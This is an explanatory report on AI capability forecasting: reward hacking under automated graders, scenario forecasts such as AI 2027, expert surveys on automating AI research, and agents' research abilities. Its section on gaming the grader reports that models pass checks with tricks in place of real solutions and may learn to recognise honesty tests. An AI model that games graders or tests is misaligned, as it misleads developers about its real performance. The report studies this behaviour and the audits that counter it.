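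Practice on checkable tasks might also improve judgement elsewhere. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained models to write programs along with proofs that they work. Success on one test rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, and the model also improved on three tests it hadn't trained on, including one in a proof language it had never seen. Those tests are much closer to the training tasks than running a research programme is. The physicists' complaints suggest that the best models of autumn 2026, though skilled at checkable problems, had not yet acquired a physicist's taste.

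### Gaming the grader

A model trained on a score learns whatever raises the score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the term "accepted errors" for wrong answers that the grader passes, such as code that works on the tests and fails on everything else. It cites models that were asked to find the general rule behind a set of labelled examples but, after training, often just listed each example's label. The grader accepted these lists because it checked only whether the labels were right.

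The score can rise while the model gets worse. Suppose a model at first solves 30% of its problems and passes the tests on another 5% using tricks that don't solve the problem, for an average score of 0.35. Later it solves 25% and passes another 35% using tricks. Its score is now 0.60, so a developer who watches only the score will think the model has improved. The problem can also grow with training, because each update reinforces tricks in proportion to their share of the accepted answers.

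Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot find these errors by studying the training record. The record contains problems, answers and scores, and a wrong answer that scored 1 leaves the same record as a right one. Their proof assumes that the grader never changes and never rejects a correct answer, but more data from the same faulty tests wouldn't help in any case. A developer needs outside information, such as an expert's audit of a sample of accepted answers. In an experiment, a language model's score rose as its correctness fell, and training with such audits reversed the decline. The Dafny-style training in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* used a similar safeguard, an integrity audit that could overrule the proof checker.

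Even in mathematics, a program can check only the theorem somebody wrote down. Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert will spot the error in two lines of code. But the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part defining the exceptional groups. In October OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code attached. In about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did.

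Labs usually score machine learning research with benchmarks, which stand in for what they want, such as a model that is more useful to their customers. An automated researcher could raise a benchmark score by training the model on similar questions, and the lab would then carry a useless change into its next large training run. Success at hacking is harder to fake this way, because an unexpected route into a real system is still a successful attack. Persuasion is similar if the developer only wants people to change their minds, since flattery and lies that work count as successes. Gaming the grader may therefore slow progress in AI research more than in some of the skills that are supposed to come later.

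### Uneven feedback within AI research

The AI safety researcher Wehner tried to forecast which areas of AI research AI will speed up tenfold first. Wehner compared five areas that make models more capable with five that make them safer. Each area received scores from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including the quality of feedback, the amount of available data, economic incentives and how much the work depends on engineering. A weighted sum of these scores gave the predicted order.

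Most capabilities research ranked as likely to speed up sooner than most safety research. The likeliest to speed up first were training efficiency and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Both have easily checked results, modest computing needs and obvious commercial value. Alignment theory, which asks how to give AI systems the right goals, ranked last because researchers can rarely tell whether they are making progress. Safety research lagged furthest behind capabilities research on feedback quality.

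The exception among the capabilities areas was the search for better pre-training algorithms, the methods by which a model first learns from text. Feedback is clear, since every run ends with a number that measures how well the model predicts text. But getting that feedback takes a lot of computing power, and Wehner expects shortages to hold the work back. An automated researcher could therefore be superhuman at building agents while people still made most of the decisions about large training runs.

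Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and chose the scores and weights by judgement, so the exact order deserves little confidence. One reader objected that the forecast assumes today's methods will continue and leaves out the kind of insight that produced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Wehner agreed that the forecast would matter much less if progress came to depend on such new designs. In that case, capabilities research would get the same slow, ambiguous feedback as alignment theory.

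Safety researchers could change the order in which AI gains capabilities by turning more of their problems into tasks with measurable scores, as Wehner recommends. They would then face the most serious form of the grader problem, because a model trained to pass an honesty test may learn to recognise the test.

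## What order do scenario forecasts from 2024 to 2026 assume?

A scenario forecast is a dated story about how AI might develop. Its authors have to decide what AI can do in each month or year, so the story implies an order of capabilities even if they never discuss it. In the best-known scenarios since 2024, AI automates AI research early and gains most other powerful skills soon afterwards. The authors give good reasons for expecting coding to come early, but they mostly assume how long it will stay ahead of other skills.

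### From propaganda to AI research

An influential early scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had a different order. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In the story, governments and political movements use language models for propaganda and censorship in the first half of the 2020s, well before AI can take over AI research. The story stops in 2026, when AI assistants are in common use.

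Much of the technology arrived roughly as Kokotajlo described. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) lists chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and teams of agents among the successes, but finds that the political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly failed. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes one of the people who wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario acknowledging that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared".

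Propaganda can fail because the model isn't persuasive, or because people ignore political messages however good they are. So this failure is weak evidence about how persuasive AI had become. It does suggest that forecasters find it easier to predict what models can do than what happens when people use them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, put AI research first. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he extrapolated the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Huge numbers of copies might then make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would then transform robotics, the other sciences and military power.

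Aschenbrenner argues for this order. He says the loop of AI improving AI requires automating only AI research, so it could start despite the difficulty of automating robotics or laboratory biology, which sceptics often raise. People do AI research entirely on computers, by reading papers, thinking of experiments, running them and interpreting the results. But he expected the same systems to resemble remote employees who could do most office work, so AI research would have a long lead only over work that needs the physical world.

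### The order in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a much more detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. A chart beside the text rates the best AI's abilities in hacking, coding, politics, bioweapons, robotics and forecasting. The story and its appendices date the main steps as follows.

| Date in the story | AI research | Other skills |
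|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 is a great help with AI research | It is a good hacker and could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at research engineering, but has only the research taste of a scientist at OpenBrain's 25th percentile | It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once |
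| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | |
| July 2027 | | A cheaper public version beats the typical OpenBrain employee, and can guide amateurs in designing a bioweapon once testers retrain it |
| August–September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | It is a superhuman hacker |
| October 2027 | | Leaked tests show "off-the-charts" skill at persuasion and bioweapons, and the ability to automate most white-collar jobs |
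| November 2027 | Agent-5 is vastly better than the best human researcher | It is better at company politics than any group of people |
| December 2027 | | AI is superintelligent at every cognitive task |

AI research has no clear lead over hacking in this story, because Agent-4 is the first model to be superhuman at either. Research leads persuasion by at most three months. The lead could be zero, since the leaked tests that describe persuasion as "off-the-charts" are also tests of Agent-4, and that phrase may or may not mean superhuman. Research skill comes first mainly in the sense that it leads to other capabilities. Agent-5 has no special training in most fields, but it can quickly teach itself to beat the top experts.

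Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote why Agent-1 is so good at helping with AI research. OpenBrain has prioritised those skills and can train on its own large codebases, and code is easy to check automatically. These reasons apply much less to research taste, which is hard for the scenario's models to learn.

OpenBrain gets around this by having its superhuman coders build better training exercises. The new exercises give a thousand copies of a model a few hundred chips and a research problem, whereas the old ones gave a model some chips and instructions for an experiment. More impressive results earn higher scores. OpenBrain has a superhuman researcher five months after the superhuman coder. This step depends on the company being able to distinguish important results from ones that merely look impressive.

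The later steps follow quickly because AI speeds up the research behind them. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. The speedup reaches threefold in January 2027, fourfold in March, and about fiftyfold in September, when the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, if persuasion needed another year of ordinary algorithmic progress, it would arrive about a week later.

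The dates for milestones after the superhuman coder come from estimates of how long each step would take if only people worked on it, adjusted for how much AI speeds up research. The lead therefore depends heavily on the speedup. A step that would take people five years takes six months if AI makes research ten times as fast throughout, but two and a half years if AI only doubles the pace.

Scott Alexander, who turned the team's forecast into a story, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he expects AI to frighten people with hacking before it frightens them with bioweapons. His reasons are that AI is improving especially fast at coding, hackers need no laboratory, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. The number of hackers affects when the public will notice the danger more than when AI will acquire the skill. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the team's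 separate study of hacking, considers whether AI could take control of the servers it runs on.

The authors were less confident about superhuman persuasion. They argued over whether to include it, but weakly predicted that it was possible. Alexander argues that charisma is an ordinary human skill, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the most charismatic people alive had reached the limit of what is possible. This is a reason to expect AI to overtake them eventually, but not by any particular date. He also thinks the scenario would end much the same way without superhuman persuasion.

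The AI Futures Project is least confident in the later part of its scenario. It runs a role-playing exercise based on the scenario, in which players work through the consequences of a superhuman coder. The project's *About Us* explains that the exercise starts in April 2027 because that is the last point that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". In the scenario, superhuman AI research, persuasion and politics all come after that date.

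### A model with the order built in

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a mathematical model of the same process, divided into three stages. AI first automates coding until it becomes an Automated Coder (AC), then improves its research taste until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Finally, it improves itself without human researchers, becoming a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and then a superintelligence.

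The model tracks coding and research taste, and estimates AI's general ability from its skill at AI research. One adjustable parameter sets how far an AI must advance beyond SAR before it counts as TED-AI. The project calls this translation "very rough" and says that only some of the model's parameters are based on data, while the rest are guesses. Users can change the guesses on the project's website, but they can't use the model to test whether persuasion or hacking comes before AI research, because it doesn't forecast either one separately.

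The model is more useful for showing how the lead depends on the pace of self-improvement. Suppose AI has just become a superhuman researcher, and the next doubling of its effect on research speed takes three months. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before, so five doublings would take a little over eight months. With the new model's median settings, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, so five would take about 22 months.

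More chips and better coding would shorten the second figure. The model's settings are very uncertain, and in 38% of its simulations the doublings speed up even without extra chips. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from AC to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in under three. AI could therefore be superhuman at AI research for only a few months in the fast cases, or for years in the slow ones, before it became superhuman at everything else.

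### How the dates changed

The story in *AI 2027* was always faster than some of its writers expected. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion (the date by which he thought it 50% likely) moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that was the likeliest single year. Other writers expected it later, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

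With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put a superhuman coder in late 2031, three to five years later than its earlier model had. The project attributed most of the change to better modelling rather than disappointing progress. The earlier model ignored that discoveries get harder to make, so it overestimated how much partly automated research would speed up progress. It also left out the chips that experiments need, a problem related to the Amdahl's law objection that slow parts of research hold up fast ones.

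During 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The table gives the two forecasters' medians for AC.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change was mostly about coding. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take people. The AI Futures Project had thought that this length doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half. The model Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the length of task he thought an AC would need to complete from three years to one.

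In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a simpler method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that AI made them twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their original speed of 1. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that an AC would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. His final date was earlier because he combined several methods and the full model lets AI speed up its own improvement.

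These forecasts still differed widely on how late an AC might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an AC by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave a median date of January 2029.

The largest revision came next, in November, after METR estimated that AI was already greatly accelerating progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

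They used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive. Extrapolating from researchers' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks gave late 2027. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running the AI Futures Model and keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate of how much AI had sped up progress.

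That last method is somewhat suspect. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. A model that fits the present only in its most extreme simulations may have other errors too. The authors looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

Their November forecasts imply a short lead for SAR. If a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance, then TED-AI arrives that year in five out of seven of the cases where SAR does, because TED-AI implies SAR. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% but expects general superintelligence to follow it quickly.

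Over nineteen months, the forecasters moved their dates years later and then years earlier, but kept the same order. In December 2025, when his dates were at their latest, Kokotajlo still expected "basically the same sequence of events" as in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later. This consistency is weak evidence for the order, because largely the same people made all these forecasts and the definitions of their milestones mostly fix the order.

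The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that its dates now describe progress as fast as is technically feasible, and acknowledges that its authors had earlier been unclear about this. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deliberate slowdown in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, developers make all their AI research public, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

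*AI 2040* recommends this deal but doesn't expect it to happen. It does predict what would follow if the deal were made. Since a treaty controls the timing, the 2040 date isn't evidence of how long AI research would stay ahead in an unrestricted race. *AI 2040* still says that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

### How *AI 2027*'s predictions fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 50% meant that reality was moving half as fast as the scenario. The 15 predictions averaged 75%, but seven were about computing power, so they averaged across categories instead and got about 65%. By August, with more data, they put the pace at 70–90%.

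They judged that by early 2026, AI helped a great deal with coding but less with the rest of AI research. It was very strong at helping human hackers, though they weren't sure how well it could hack alone. They thought bioweapons skill was on track, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. So coding and hacking had advanced together, as in the story.

The prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research, the one most relevant to the research-first order, did badly at first. Second Thoughts pointed out that by the authors' own estimate, this speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the overall figure of 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue was a better sign of real usefulness and had since overtaken the revenue prediction.

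By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Some of the apparent turnaround comes from revised estimates. After publishing *AI 2027*, its authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, which made later progress look worse. Nobody measures the speedup directly, so the 17% and the five-month lead are both imprecise.

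The story's political predictions were less accurate than its technical ones. In the story, China merges its best AI projects and makes computing power a national priority in mid-2026, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this does not seem to have happened. The authors thought their biggest error was their forecast of how much the public would care about AI, though they blamed this partly on a poorly chosen survey question. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months in the story, but *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* put the gap between the top American companies at two months or less.

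A closer race between AI companies might shorten the period in which AI's skill at AI research is visibly ahead of its other skills. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can keep its best models for its own research because its rivals are months behind. A company with a one-month lead would have more reason to sell its best model immediately, and outsiders would then soon discover what else the model can do.

Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These results are evidence about the speed of AI progress,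 and a forecaster could be right about speed but wrong about whether research or persuasion comes first.

### Forecasts that start elsewhere

Other authors don't treat AI research as a special case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to reorganise their work around those products. They expect the last step to take decades, because organisations change slowly and dangerous uses call for caution.

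On this view, an automated AI researcher would speed up invention, but hospitals, courts and factories would still take years to adopt the results. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI might become superhuman at AI research first, simply because it never becomes superhuman at persuasion.

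*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI becoming a superhuman researcher. Companies, governments and media organisations replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better. Economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As that need fades, people lose influence, even if no AI plans to seize power. The AI skills that matter most in this account are those of ordinary workers, officials and entertainers.

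Kulveit and colleagues' argument is compatible with AI research coming first. An automated researcher could speed up the replacement of people, but they need only assume that AI eventually becomes competitive at most jobs. If they are right, the order matters less than *AI 2027* implies, because a society could lose control through many moderately capable systems while people were still the best AI researchers.

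Epoch AI's GATE (2025) is an economic model that divides work into many tasks and automates more of them as effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms) grows. Tasks that need the least effective compute are automated first. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give human-level general AI in 2034. The model deals much more with investment and growth than with a lone superhuman researcher. Its path is smooth partly because it models automation as steady progress through a list of tasks.

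The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published scenarios in 2025 for both fast and slow AI progress. In the slower ones, AI research never sets off a runaway loop. Progress levels off or stays gradual, and outcomes depend on how well companies and governments use the AI they have. A forecaster can therefore accept impressive coding agents and still reject the research-first order, by assuming that such agents do not lead to a fully automated researcher.

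| Forecast | First capability | Lead time | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) | Propaganda and censorship | Years before automated AI research | Assumed in the story |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | AI research, along with much office work | About a year before superintelligence | Argued: the work happens on computers, and automating it is enough to start the loop |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Coding, then AI research and hacking together | Zero to three months over persuasion; four months over superintelligence | Argued for coding: company priorities, plentiful code and easy checking. Largely assumed after that |
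| AI Futures Model (2025) | Coding, then research taste | Months to years, depending on the settings | Built into the model, which estimates general ability from research skill |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI research | Probably under a year before TED-AI | Same order, with a faster recent pace |
| *AI 2040* (2026) | Not comparable | A treaty delays superintelligence until 2040 | A recommended policy sets the pace |
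| *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) | None singled out | Decades for AI to spread | Argued: organisations adopt technology slowly |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | Ordinary work, administration and culture | None needed | Argued: competition leads institutions to replace people |
| GATE (2025) | Tasks that need the least effective compute | Gradual, with general AI around 2034 | Built into the model |
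| Centre for Future Generations, slower branches (2025) | Everyday uses of existing AI | No runaway loop | Assumed: progress levels off or stays gradual |

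## Why do surveys of experts put the AI researcher among the last jobs to be automated?

Most scenario writers expect AI to take over AI research early. But in large surveys, AI researchers have predicted that machines will replace truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons long before they replace AI researchers. Some answers put the replacement of AI researchers more than a century away.

### Three surveys

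The research group AI Impacts and its collaborators ran the main series of these surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, each time contacting people who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences. The first survey drew 352 replies, or 21% of those contacted (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The second drew 738 replies. The third drew 2,778 replies, or 15% of those contacted (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

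One group of respondents in each round answered questions about jobs. In the later rounds, a job counted as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in its own right, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They then estimated when each of four jobs would become fully automatable, and finally when all jobs would. A different group estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts put the chance of each milestone at 50%.

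| | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Early to mid-2030s |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Later than 2053 |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | After the surgeon, before 2116 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2116 |
| Every task | 2061 | 2047 |

In 2016, respondents who took their first degrees in Europe predicted that the AI researcher's job would be automated in 2096, while those who took them in Asia predicted 2125 and those in North America 2140. The Asian group also predicted that *every* job would be automated by 2120, so its two forecasts cannot both be right.

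The estimated date for automating the AI researcher also changed unusually much between surveys. The journal version of the survey paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), compares the 2022 and 2023 answers of respondents who were asked to name a year for a given probability. Their estimate of the time until an AI researcher had a 50% chance of being automatable fell by about 22 years, with a margin of error of 13 years either way. The estimate for surgeons fell by six years, and the one for truck drivers hardly changed. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which gave respondents good reason to reconsider, but people with a settled view of how hard their job is to automate would probably not have changed their estimates so much. About one in ten of those who saw the question about AI researchers skipped it, a higher share than for any other question.

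### Predictions that events have overtaken

The surveys are best read as a record of what researchers believed at the time, because AI has already progressed faster than some of the answers predicted. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model (train it further to do better on a chosen test) without help by 2028. By September 2026, OpenAI's research intern was doing much longer research tasks. Respondents expected AI to be able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 2050, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. A strict grader might not count that solution, because the question ruled out human help and OpenAI's staff gave some, but the forecast was still off by about two decades. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in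 about 2050, and the problems that AI solved in 2026 are far harder than any contest question.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades the 2016 predictions, warns that it is "hard and subjective" to say when AI first achieved something. Some of those predictions were too early. In 2016, respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 still placed this in the future. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks between 2016 and the later rounds, and the predicted dates for 15 of them had moved later.

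Respondents were therefore too hopeful about some physical work and far too cautious about mathematics. This casts doubt on the order they predicted as well as the dates. In 2023 they expected a machine to wire a new house ten years before AI could solve a Millennium problem, and that order now looks wrong. AI research has much more in common with mathematics than with wiring houses or driving trucks.

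### A 69-year gap between tasks and jobs

The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a published machine learning study by 2035. They thought that by 2042 it could take a research question, carry out the study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Yet they expected the AI researcher's whole job to be automated later than the surgeon's, which puts it at least a decade after 2042.

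Asked about work in general, respondents in 2023 expected machines to beat people at every task by 2047 but to be capable of every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have roughly agreed. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it.

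One possible reason is that a job is fully automated only when its hardest task is. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and each has an even chance of being automatable by 2040. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are automatable by then is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Real tasks tend to become automatable together, so the true effect is weaker. But it still appears in another survey, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). People at three AI conferences in 2018 thought AI had an even chance of being able to do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, but 99% only within 50.

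This is a good explanation of why experts expect the AI researcher's job to be automated later than writing a paper. In the paper-writing task, somebody gives the AI a research question, so it doesn't need the research taste to choose one. But this can't explain why they expect the job to be automated later than "every task", because "every task" already includes the hardest parts of AI research.

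Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would adopt AI, despite the instruction not to. That could account for part of the 69-year gap, since the word "occupation" brings to mind employers, laws and unions. But it explains poorly why the AI researcher comes so late. Driverless trucks face road laws, insurers and a nervous public, while AI companies start using a better research tool as soon as they have one. Yet respondents expected truck drivers to be automated decades before AI researchers.

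The AI researchers surveyed may understand the difficulties of their own work better than those of other jobs. They know how often an experiment fails for reasons nobody wrote down, whereas surgery looks simpler to people who have never done it. Or they may overestimate how hard their own work is to automate, as people in any profession might. Both explanations predict a late date for the AI researcher. Testing between them would require asking surgeons and truck drivers the same questions, which AI Impacts did not do.

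When respondents in 2023 named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, 91 chose one in computing or mathematics, more than in any other category. The life, physical and social sciences came next with 77. The result may reflect professional pride, but the order of the questions may also have prompted it. In the questionnaire published by AI Impacts (2022), "AI researcher" was the job respondents had read about most recently before this question.

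Pride also can't explain why the respondents' dates for mathematics were too late, since most of them aren't mathematicians. More likely, they overestimated how hard abstract thinking would be for machines. That would make their date for the AI researcher too late for the same reason.

### How the wording and the averaging affect the dates

AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. It asked the other half how likely the event was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions should give the same forecast. In 2023, those asked for years predicted that machines would beat humans at every task in 17 years, while those asked for probabilities predicted 34 years.

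The second version has a further problem when the job is AI researcher, because someone who gives a 30% chance within 50 years hasn't said when the chance will reach 50%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three answers and then averaged the curves, so the very late dates depend partly on the shape of the curve.

Averaging also gives sceptics a large influence on the date. Suppose six in ten respondents expect AI to be able to do the job eventually, and the other four think it never will. The average probability reaches 50% only in the year by which the first group is 83% sure that AI will be able to do the job (0.5 ÷ 0.6). That may be decades after the year that most of them think is most likely, so a group can produce a combined date of 2100 even if hardly anyone in it expects 2100. Some respondents answered "never" to questions in the survey.

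### Interviews with AI researchers

Interviews let researchers say which parts of the job they have in mind. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as writing and debugging code, rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. They said AI still lacked reliability, originality and the ability to plan open-ended work. Thinking of hypotheses took relatively little of their time, but a project's success depended on it.

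They disagreed about how far this would go. Two expected that by 2029 AI agents would turn a plain description of an experiment into working code and run it, which might automate half or more of their current work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one researcher called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four expected something in between. OpenAI's research intern is close to what the first two described, and it arrived about three years before 2029.

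A year later, in August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger heard bolder predictions when they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes on more of the research, and finally works without people. One researcher at a leading company said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Owen's interviewees had seen a much wider gap between coding and ML R&D.

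Some people remained sceptical. At about the same time, Ege Erdil told Transformer, for its article *When AI starts writing itself*, that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks on its own, and that automating AI R&D would be vastly harder. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have since made his first claim outdated.

Who took part probably affects the answers in both the interviews and the surveys. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many because they had written about self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects, and others through personal contacts and recommendations. People who take automated AI research seriously were therefore more likely to take part. The surveys have the opposite bias. In 2023, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate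 survey from 2019, also drew more heavily on academics. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at the leading companies, who see the newest models first but also have a financial interest in them.

The best-known forecasting panels predict when general AI will arrive, not when AI research will be automated, so they don't offer a neutral alternative to expert surveys on this question. On Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, the median date for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. Superforecasters are not clearly a better source, since in Todd's comparison they underestimated recent AI progress even more than AI experts did.

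### Do the surveys contradict a research-first order?

AI Impacts' standard for automating the AI researcher's job is quite close to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. Both require AI to do the whole job without people. The milestone is harder in one respect, because the AI has to match the world's best researchers, while the survey's standard is human workers in general. So respondents really did disagree with the scenario writers about whether AI would master ordinary jobs or AI research first.

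The experts said much less about other powerful capabilities. AI Impacts did not ask them when AI would be superhuman at persuasion, strategy or hacking. Of the jobs it asked about, retail sales comes closest to testing persuasion, but a machine could replace a shop assistant by being cheap, patient and well informed about the products. In 2023, 79% of respondents thought that AI manipulating public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, but this does not show whether they expected such manipulation before automated AI research.

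Respondents also doubted that very capable AI would quickly become superhuman at everything. Asked to suppose that machines could already beat people at every task, they gave a median 10% chance that machines would be *vastly* better at all professions within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also reports that 53% gave at least a roughly even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. Many therefore accepted that AI could greatly speed up research, even though their colleagues expected AI researchers to be among the last workers automated.

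The surveys are weak evidence against AI becoming superhuman at AI research first, mainly because the same experts were so wrong about mathematics. Of the items on their list that AI has clearly mastered, mathematics is the closest to AI research. Their distinction between single research tasks and the whole job has held up better, since AI in 2026 was much better at carrying out research tasks than at choosing them.

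## Which parts of AI research can AI do, and which can it not?

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents real AI research tasks and recorded where the agents failed. The agents wrote the code, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments with little help. They were much worse at deciding which experiments mattered and noticing when an approach wasn't working.

### From deciding to writing up

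Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in the order of a research project. Researchers *decide* what to work on, *design* the experiments, *build* the code and datasets, *run* the training, *analyse* the results and *communicate* them. Running covers three different jobs: watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the public product online. On its scale, Epoch rates a task 2 if AI speeds up parts of it while a person does most of the directing, and 4 if AI completes most of it from a general request and a person only corrects and approves.

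Epoch AI calls these ratings "quite subjective", so it helps that OpenAI sorted its own researchers' use of coding agents into the same six categories. In January 2026, writing research and infrastructure code was the largest use. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and watching training runs. Some teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during the year and one team stopped holding them.

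High-level planning was still a minimal share of the text agents produced. This suggests that AI does the most in the middle of a project and the least at the start. The share of text may exaggerate the difference, because deciding to cancel a project takes one sentence, while its code can run to thousands of lines.

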